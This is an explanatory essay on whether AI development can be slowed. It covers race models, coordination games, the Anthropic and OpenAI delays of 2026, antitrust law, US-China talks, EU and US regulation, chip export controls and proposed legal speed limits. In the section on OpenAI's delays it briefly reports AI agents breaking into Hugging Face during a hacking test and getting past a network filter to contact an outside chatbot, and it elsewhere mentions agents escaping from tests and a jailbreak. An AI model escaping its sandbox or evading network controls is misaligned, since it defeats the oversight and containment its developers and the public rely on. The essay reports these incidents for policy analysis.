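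Selection also takes time. If adopting a technology lets one country's economy grow two percentage points a year faster than another of the same size, it will be twice as large after 35 years but only 0.2% larger after six weeks. Adaptationism therefore implies little about short delays unless the advantage is enormous, as it may be in AI. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows 11-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that continued for six weeks while an equal rival paused would end up with about 32% more effective compute.

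### What happens when teams race to build AI first?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a simple mathematical model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each of n teams has a capability c, set at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI, which works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

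A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where nobody minds who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If one team reduces its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

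s = μ / (en)

If this comes to more than 1, every team takes complete precautions.

If two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1 both start at a precaution level of s = 0.9, each can raise its expected payoff by taking fewer precautions. Cutting s by 0.01 adds 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.009 by improving the team's chance of winning and subtracts 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 by increasing the danger. Both teams have this incentive, so they keep cutting until s = 0.5, where the gain and loss from another 0.01 cut are both 0.005 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team's expected payoff is then 0.25, half of what it would be if both took complete precautions.

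The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, because each has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose by making its own AI riskier. However, adding teams lowers the danger when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more competitors.

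Information about capabilities is dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will help them win. A team that knows it is behind cuts its precautions to catch up. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes precautions of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team and e is the enmity between teams. The leader can be careful when it is far ahead, but in a close race it cuts its precautions almost to nothing.

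The model omits several things that affect AI's pace. It doesn't represent time, so it cannot show how long a team would wait. Each team chooses only once, so none can respond when a rival slows down. Only one team can win, whereas several AI companies have sold similar products at the same time for years. Armstrong and colleagues designed the model to show which changes reduce danger, and their clearest result is that less enmity between teams always helps. They suggest joint projects, shared discoveries and agreements on common aims.

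### Is racing always the best reply?

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both waited. In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development has this structure. He lists five conditions: many independent actors, choices that harm others, a higher payoff for each actor that races, a better result for all if everyone held back, and no easy way to enforce an agreement.

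The third condition is the doubtful one, since it may not hold if winning is itself dangerous. Katja Grace has argued that each side may then do best by copying the other. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), offers illustrative odds. A developer might think AI has an 80% chance of going well if the developer wins the race and 60% if a rival does. That developer would be foolish to stop alone.

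But suppose the odds would be 90% if both waited and would average 70% if both raced, since each would win half the time. If the rival waits, waiting gives 90% and racing gives 80%. If the rival races, waiting gives 60% and racing gives 70%. Game theorists call this an assurance game. With these numbers, a developer should wait if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to wait too.

This reasoning works only for a developer that cares mainly about whether AI goes well. One that cares mostly about its own profits is still in a prisoner's dilemma. A company's shareholders and staff also disagree about the danger, so a rival cannot easily tell whether that company is in a prisoner's dilemma.

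Dasdan's main practical evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on controlling such weapons. The war is weak evidence about AI companies, which are not fighting for survival in the same way. Dasdan wrote in December 2025 that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but within a year OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced one.

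Even in a prisoner's dilemma, rivals can cooperate if they meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Suppose two developers agree to wait 26 weeks, but one cheats. The cheater gains one unit of advantage each week until its rival notices. Both then race, and the cheater loses half a unit for each of the remaining weeks. If the rival notices after four weeks, the cheater gains four units and loses eleven. If the rival takes 20 weeks, the cheater gains 20 and loses three. The cheater has a net gain only if the rival takes about nine weeks or more to notice.

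Armstrong and colleagues found that a race can become more dangerous when teams know about one another's capabilities. Verifying a delay need not create the same danger, because rivals need to know whether a training run has started, which reveals much less about how good the resulting model would be.

### Can too much competition slow innovation?

Competition can also slow development without anyone choosing to slow down, by removing the profits that pay for research. *Competition and Innovation: An Inverted-U Relationship* (Aghion et al., 2005) compared the profit margins of British listed companies between 1973 and 1994 with their patents, giving more weight to patents that were cited more often. Innovation was highest in industries with moderate competition and lower in those with very little or a great deal.

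One explanation is that the effect of competition on innovation depends on how evenly matched the companies are. For example, two equally good firms might earn $50 billion each when competition is weak. If one moves ahead, it earns $60 billion, a gain of only $10 billion. Under fierce competition, equal firms earn $10 billion each, so a firm that moves ahead and earns $60 billion gains $50 billion. Competition therefore encourages evenly matched firms to innovate.

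Competition has the opposite effect on a firm that has fallen behind and earns nothing. Catching up is worth $50 billion to it if competition is weak but only $10 billion if competition is fierce. As competition increases, evenly matched firms break away from each other faster and laggards try less hard to catch up. More industries then consist of one leader and several discouraged followers, and innovation falls.

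The leading American AI developers are closely matched, so by this reasoning more competition should make them invest more. It might discourage developers who are further behind, especially if they expect a price war by the time they catch up. Anthropic's high profit margin on serving customers suggests that price competition has not yet eliminated the reward for leading. The inverted U is also not settled, since a later study of American companies by Aamir Hashmi found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation.

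### What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic delayed?

OpenAI's delays followed accidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises scored tasks, for models it was preparing to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its own account, *Path to Astra* (2026).

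On 20 September an agent in another training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A week later OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

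Rivals kept launching models after OpenAI paused. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days later. Anthropic then released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to the newsletter Tech Trenches. These launches show that rivals did not slow down to match the pause. They are weak evidence that rivals sped up to exploit it, because all four models were probably close to completion when OpenAI paused.

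Anthropic held back the release of Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei wrote in October that the delay had probably lost the company much of its several-month lead.

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed development itself, moving the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei explained that Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve the security of its model weights (the parameters a thief would need to copy a model) and its models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches human intentions). He added that no incident had prompted the decision.

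The delay took up staff as well as time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It also fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems and set up isolated computers for its most sensitive models. But Amodei wrote in a footnote, reported by the Russian magazine Profil, that smaller-scale work was continuing and would recover some, though far from all, of the lost time. Anthropic's computers also had other uses, such as serving customers and further training existing models.

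Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up nearly half its lead. Its lead over Chinese developers was probably safer, because he thought they were usually six to twelve months behind the Americans. That fits the race model, in which a leader far ahead of its rivals can be careful without being overtaken. RogerDearnaley guesses that the delay also did Anthropic less harm because OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own troubles.

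Amodei does not think competition allows a long stop. In the essay, quoted in an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also said Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. His long-run view is close to Dafoe's, but he evidently believed Anthropic could survive waiting until January.

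Anthropic also promised that, after training each model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using the model for research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei described this as a small first step towards a speed limit on self-improvement. If a developer produced such a model every 17 weeks and could do no useful research with the old one during the wait, each cycle would be about 12% longer. The effect should be smaller because the old model remains available. Amodei wants a much longer wait to be compulsory for every frontier developer.

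OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day with a statement asking all frontier developers to promise never to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if doing so meant losing control of it. Tech Trenches notes that the statement set no threshold or timetable and named nobody to enforce the promise. The statement also did not commit OpenAI to a delay matching Anthropic's.

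### Did investors reward the delay?

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, to $106.45. The company joined a major share index at the end of that day's trading, which may explain the rise. If investors were instead pleased about the delay, competition for capital would be less of an obstacle to slowing down than most people assume.

The index company MSCI publishes lists of shares that many investment funds copy. When MSCI adds a company, these funds have to buy its shares whatever they think of its plans, usually near the close of trading on the day of the change. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic To Join MSCI Large Cap And FTSE Global Indexes* reported the change more than a week in advance, so other traders could buy early, hoping to sell to the funds at a higher price. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares were available to trade, according to Asianet Newsable's *ANT Stock’s $1.5T Debut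 Won’t Immediately Move The Needle*, so a moderate number of orders could move the price a long way.

The timing of the rise within the day does not distinguish between the two explanations. Profil reports that the stock had risen 11.4% by shortly after one o'clock in New York. That was about 70% of the day's total gain, and it came well before the funds would have done most of their buying. It could have come from people who liked the essay or from traders preparing for the close. Joining an index also does not always raise a stock's price. The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) reports that SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the Nasdaq 100 in July.

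The shares were also recovering before Amodei published his essay. According to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026), a German market report, they had fallen as low as $73.85 on 25 November. By the last close before the essay, they had risen 24% to $91.88.

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus on 26 October that it had put off pretraining a new model "for more than a month", and listed the possible loss of ground to competitors as a risk. Investors who read the prospectus had therefore known about the delay for a month before the rise on 30 November, so the rise is poor evidence of what they thought of waiting. Investors paid a high price for the shares in November, after the disclosure, which is slightly better evidence that a short delay did not frighten them.

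### Can outsiders check that a developer is waiting?

Tech Trenches complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining begins. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough to continue. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes, suggests that the company may have finished pretraining one set of models and reached a natural break.

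The prospectus partly addresses the criticism. A false statement in it could expose Anthropic to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. Employees could also reveal a fake delay. But a rival could not learn from either safeguard how much training continued in the meantime.

The 14-day wait is harder to check. It does not apply to research on alignment, security or safety, and Anthropic decides which projects qualify for this exemption. A technique for making a model follow instructions more reliably could easily serve both exempt and non-exempt research. Tech Trenches found no commitment to record which projects used the new model or to publish such a record.

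Outside evaluators could do some of this. Researchers from METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff. People with similar access could check the company's computing records for a large pretraining run, which occupies thousands of chips for weeks. But in the public version of the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A rival would have to trust the evaluators, and they would have to be free to announce that a developer had broken its promise.

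### Could the companies agree to slow down together?

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat an agreement between competitors simply to produce less as illegal without weighing its benefits. A company may delay its own model, but two companies that agreed to delay theirs could face prosecution and lawsuits from customers for three times their losses.

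A good motive may not protect developers from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978, holding that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether competition is harmful.

Governments have also punished agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing to delay equipment that reduced smog, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. These carmakers held back technology that would have protected the public, whereas AI developers would be delaying technology they considered dangerous. A judge might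 treat AI developers differently for that reason, but few company lawyers would want to rely on that.

Antitrust law also makes checking harder, because rivals who exchange training schedules create evidence of a possible agreement. An independent evaluator could collect the schedules and report only whether each company had kept its own public promise.

Companies have safer ways to act together. They can jointly ask Congress for a law that delays all of them. The government can also sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle mainly when the government does not want the companies to slow down.

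### Could the United States and China wait together?

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, a few weeks' delay would leave the Americans ahead, but a two-year stop would let the Chinese catch up unless they stopped as well. The gap may close more slowly if Chinese developers learn by copying American models, because an American pause would leave them fewer advances to copy.

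The American and Chinese governments each have reasons to doubt the other's promises. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese officials see this as an attempt to hold their country back. They could see an American proposal for a joint pause the same way, as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. American officials worry that China would sign an agreement and keep developing AI in secret.

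Rivals that can verify only part of a promise can limit their agreement to that part, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1963 test ban treaty. In earlier talks, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil to check for underground nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They left underground tests out of the treaty and banned the kinds they could detect from a distance. For AI, the equivalent might be a limit on the largest training runs, since satellites can observe the buildings and power supply of the data centres these runs need. But satellite images cannot show whether a data centre is training a new model or serving customers, so such a limit would probably need inspectors or monitoring equipment inside.

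The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not agreed to limit it. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The Chinese statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump said that weekend that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to the Associated Press.

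An incident channel could still make a later agreement easier. If an AI system attacked a Chinese network by accident, for example, American officials could explain what happened before China treated the attack as deliberate. That would reduce the risk of a crisis and give officials some practice in checking each other's claims. But the channel would not show whether either country was training a more capable model.

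## Can regulation slow AI development?

A developer that delays a model on its own may lose customers to its rivals, but a law can make every developer in a country wait at once. How much this slows development depends on what the law restricts:

- A rule on training, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size, delays the next model directly.
- A rule on release postpones the income from a finished model, but not necessarily the work on its successor.
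- A rule on use, such as a ban on AI in hiring, takes away some customers and mostly affects diffusion.
- A rule on chips or data centres limits how much computation developers can buy, and therefore how many large training runs they can carry out.

Neither the United States nor the European Union requires a developer to get permission before training a frontier model. The rules in force mostly cover what developers publish, what they may sell and where chips can go.

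### Do any laws reach training?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general law on frontier models. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to demand documents from developers, examine their models and order them to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

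The maximum fine depends on the previous year's turnover, which makes it small for a company growing as fast as Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, so a 3% fine would be about $138 million. That is roughly what the company would lose by releasing a model a week late, if each new model raised its revenue by 10%. Based on its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, the fine in 2027 could be about $1 billion or more. Exclusion from the European market would harm a developer more, but it could keep training models for customers outside Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation, and released it elsewhere.

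The Commission has so far only asked questions. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how often their agents had escaped from tests and which incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said investigations could follow, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She also admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

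The AI Act may not cover those incidents. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* argued that the Act applies once a model escapes from a test and affects the European market. On that reading, regulators could act after an accident, but a developer might be able to train a model and use it for research without their involvement if it kept the model inside a secure laboratory.

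The EU has postponed the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides on loans. An amendment that Reed Smith dates to 27 July 2026 moved them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. These duties mostly affect diffusion, and Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that postponing them does not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. The article also expresses doubt that the AI Office has enough staff to use those powers, and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise such models by 2030.

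One European rule on use did take effect on schedule. Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The maximum fine is 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for a frontier developer that neglects its safety duties. But the ban should barely affect the pace of AI, because developers can block such images and keep nearly all their business.

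American states have also passed laws on frontier models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, and Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes all three as transparency laws, and Anthropic supported them.

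Transparency laws can reveal a danger, but they don't give a state the power to stop a training run. The maximum penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation, which is seven minutes of revenue for Anthropic at its October run rate. Developers may also treat the safety documents these laws require as a formality. thezvi claims in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy SB 53 and keeps another for its real decisions.

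The White House has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press reported that the companies had agreed to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditors might expose careless work, but the accord does not by itself delay any model.

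Stricter proposals have failed or are still waiting for a vote. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of very large AI models to have safeguards in place before training began, including a way to shut the model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium* (Lichfield, 2025) describes another Californian bill, SB 813, which proposed a regulator that would certify AI models according to their developers' plans for reducing risk.

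Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Anthropic's October run rate is about $220 million a day, so a single fine of that size would hardly influence its plans. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

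### Who took Claude Fable 5 offline?

The US government's most forceful action against a frontier model used export law. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both models to all foreign nationals, wherever they were. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for everyone, although the government had not ordered a global shutdown. S&P Global (2026) attributes the shutdown to the difficulty of telling American and foreign users apart on such a scale.

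Two weeks later Commerce allowed some trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

The government was apparently worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration Anthropic had seen found only a few minor software flaws, all previously known, which other public models could also find. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), a partner that CNN identified as Amazon reported the jailbreak. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that the decision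 rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the flaw, and the public evidence does not settle who was right.

Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions the letter cited. One is a regulation on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The other is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

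Even if those provisions covered the models, Commerce would have to show that using one counts as exporting it. Fable's users receive answers but never see the model's parameters or code, and Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could reply that foreign developers copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing, because the rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States exempt compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, and Commerce lifted it a week later.

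The order restricted access to finished models and did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. But it also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, so a longer ban could have slowed research. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems.

The order also affected other developers. OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. A presidential order that June had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government a model up to 30 days before release. Developers may not regard the arrangement as voluntary, because Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part.

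### Why are chips easier to control than software?

The Commerce Department had more practice controlling chip exports. According to Just Security, it had regularly sent "is informed" letters to companies that export semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China. Because a government can count such goods and stop them at a border, they are easier to control than a file, which it cannot recall once someone has copied it.

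*The Closing Window* (Peter Barnett, 2026) estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while a few chips can run the finished model. (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI work, and is not the Barnett who co-wrote the Mechanize essay.) The parameters of the largest openly available models fill about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to send at one gigabit per second. Developers also save many copies during training, and nobody has found a way to prove to an outsider that every copy has been deleted.

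AI chips come from a handful of factories, and most of the world's AI computing power is in fairly few large data centres. These need substations and cooling equipment, which make them about as easy to find as a nuclear plant. Encryption software, by contrast, spread despite American controls because anyone could copy it.

American controls on selling advanced AI chips to China are the clearest example of a current rule that affects AI training. Some evidence suggests they slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips rather than money. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, a Chinese company, and had gone back to Nvidia's.

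Other evidence suggests that the export controls did not slow Chinese developers by much. DeepSeek used about 2,000 Nvidia chips to train a model that rivalled leading American ones. Nvidia had slowed the connections between these chips to comply with the first controls, so DeepSeek's engineers put some of their effort into working around the limit and using the chips more efficiently. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers also took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024.

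Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, has estimated that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023. US export controls on chips may account for part of that gap, but so may Chinese developers' smaller budgets. Distillation, which trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, narrows the gap. The US government has also changed the rules repeatedly, and in December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell a fairly powerful chip to approved Chinese customers. The controls have probably delayed Chinese developers, but we cannot tell from the evidence whether the delay was weeks or years.

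### Could governments lose the power to restrain AI?

The Closing Window argues that governments could restrain AI today but may lose the ability before they decide to use it. Barnett starts from a plan in which governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, and track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made the limit less effective, and rival states would inspect one another. People could keep using existing models that were not dangerous.

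Barnett then looks for developments that would defeat the plan:

- Too many chips could end up in places that governments cannot find or inspect.
- Researchers could learn to train powerful models with less computation, or across many small sites connected by the internet.
- Someone could create a catastrophically dangerous model. Governments would then have to watch every group of chips able to run it, which is much harder than watching large training sites.
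- Societies could come to depend on AI, developers could gain political influence, or the United States and China could go to war.

He thinks some of these can be reversed, such as a state's refusal to accept inspectors, but others are almost impossible to undo, such as the discovery of a better training method or the leak of a model. Because he thinks nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, he recommends cheap early steps, such as recording where chips are, building location trackers into new ones and developing ways to check what the chips are doing.

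The urgency depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips today will need only 100 after

ln(1,000) / ln(g) years

assuming the chips themselves do not improve. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. At 3, governments would have more than six years before a small, easily hidden site could train such a model. At 60, they would have about 20 months. Even the lower rate may be too pessimistic for small sites, since Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found in 2025 that much of the past improvement in training methods helped large models far more than small ones.

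Barnett also assumes that restraint must be almost impossible to evade. That is reasonable if a single forbidden model could cause a catastrophe, but a rule that some developers evade could still slow development, even if it didn't cap it permanently. If every legal developer stopped at today's level and a secret project had 5% of a leading developer's chips, the project would need about two years and nine months to catch up, with methods improving threefold a year (ln 20 / ln 3).

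His claim that a single dangerous model could defeat the whole plan holds better for some dangers than others. A terrorist who wanted instructions for making a pathogen might need only one copy running on a few chips. A group using a stolen model to do AI research would need many more chips to run thousands of copies and test their ideas. Governments could still watch for sites with that many chips.

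Barnett expects developers to lobby against restraint, and many have opposed regulation. But the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have publicly asked for some kind of limit, which he does not anticipate. Inspection is the harder political problem. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive checks of nuclear sites under the START treaties even though they distrusted each other. But those treaties covered weapons that neither side sold to customers, whereas AI inspectors would enter private companies' data centres.

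### Have voters limited the building of data centres?

Americans' distrust of AI has become a political force. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by NDTV, 73% said technology companies had not done enough to prevent harm to society, and 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys from the Financial Times cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

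On a Thursday after the election, shares in Nvidia fell 9.3%, AMD 17.3%, CoreWeave 9.8% and GE Vernova, which makes power equipment, 7.5%. NDTV links these falls to fears that a Democratic Congress would slow data-centre construction. But the Nasdaq index also fell 5.5% that day, so Nvidia did only 3.8 percentage points worse than the market. AMD fell almost twice as far as Nvidia, which suggests that investors had other worries about AMD.

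The fall in share prices reflects what investors expected, since Congress had not passed any limit when they sold. The new members do not take their seats until January 2027, and President Trump could veto their bills. Overriding a veto requires a two-thirds majority in both houses. An investor quoted by NDTV thinks sweeping laws are unlikely before 2029 and expects hearings and closer scrutiny instead. Even without new laws, falling share prices can slow construction if they make it harder to raise money. But two weeks after the election, Anthropic completed the largest share sale in history.

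The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act is the federal bill that alarmed investors most directly. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced it in June 2026 to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes laws against the dangers of AI. It has not got beyond committee. Even if it passed, developers could keep using their existing data centres. A banker told NDTV that sites already under construction should keep new models on schedule through 2028, and that the risk is to later projects.

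Local opponents have done more than Congress to hold up data centres. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of American data centre projects that local opponents had blocked or delayed by March 2025. Only $18 billion of that was blocked, and a company refused in one county can apply in the next. Texas, a favourite location for new sites, is harder to replace. Its pause on grid approvals delays data centres that still need a connection, but those already connected can keep training models. Companies would find a statewide or national power shortage harder to avoid than one county's refusal.

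Amodei thinks hostility to data centres is largely an outlet for broader economic anxieties about AI. If he is right, paying for the extra electricity, as Anthropic has promised to do, will not end the hostility. If more people lost their jobs to AI, opposition could grow even while power bills stayed flat.

### How would a legal speed limit work?

In June 2026 Amodei proposed that the government test frontier models and block the release of dangerous ones, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. By November his second essay on pacing AI had proposed that regulators also be able to block training and a company's internal use of a model, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Developers would have to assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use a new one internally, and give outside evaluators the same access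 as an employee.

Two of Amodei's proposals would directly limit the pace of AI development. Under the first, a developer that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop further frontier models. A government agency could extend the wait, and some safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to the control rods that keep a nuclear reaction from speeding up.

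A simple calculation shows why the comparison fits. Suppose a new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of w days, the developer must use the old model and completes work that the new one would have finished in w/s days. The wait therefore adds

w × (1 − 1/s) days

to the time before the next model. The table assumes that the next model would otherwise arrive after 120 days and that research speed sets the whole schedule.

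| Research speed with the new model (old model = 1) | Days added by a 60-day wait | Days added by a 90-day wait | Longer cycle with a 90-day wait |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.1 | 5 | 8 | 7% |
| 1.5 | 20 | 30 | 25% |
| 2 | 30 | 45 | 38% |
| 5 | 48 | 72 | 60% |

The rule would slow development only a little while each model was only slightly more useful to researchers than the last, and much more if AI began to do most of the research. It would slow development less than the table implies if developers were waiting for chips anyway. Developers could also avoid the rule by training a series of models, each only a little better than the last, so that none counted as much more capable.

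Amodei's other proposal would forbid developers to train or deploy models above certain levels of capability until their safety measures had caught up. He prefers this to a limit on computation but leaves the levels to a qualified agency. Regulators would have to keep lowering a limit on computation as training methods improved, but could leave a capability threshold unchanged. However, a capability threshold is harder to apply before training, because developers can calculate a training run's computation in advance but often learn what a model can do only after training it.

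In OpenAI's statement of 30 November, Altman and Brockman called for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A developer would have to prove it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people could still see and understand what the model was doing.

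To measure a model's level, OpenAI suggests perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

Here N is the number of text fragments in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that gives the right fragment a probability of one quarter every time has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it one half every time has a perplexity of 2, so lower is better.

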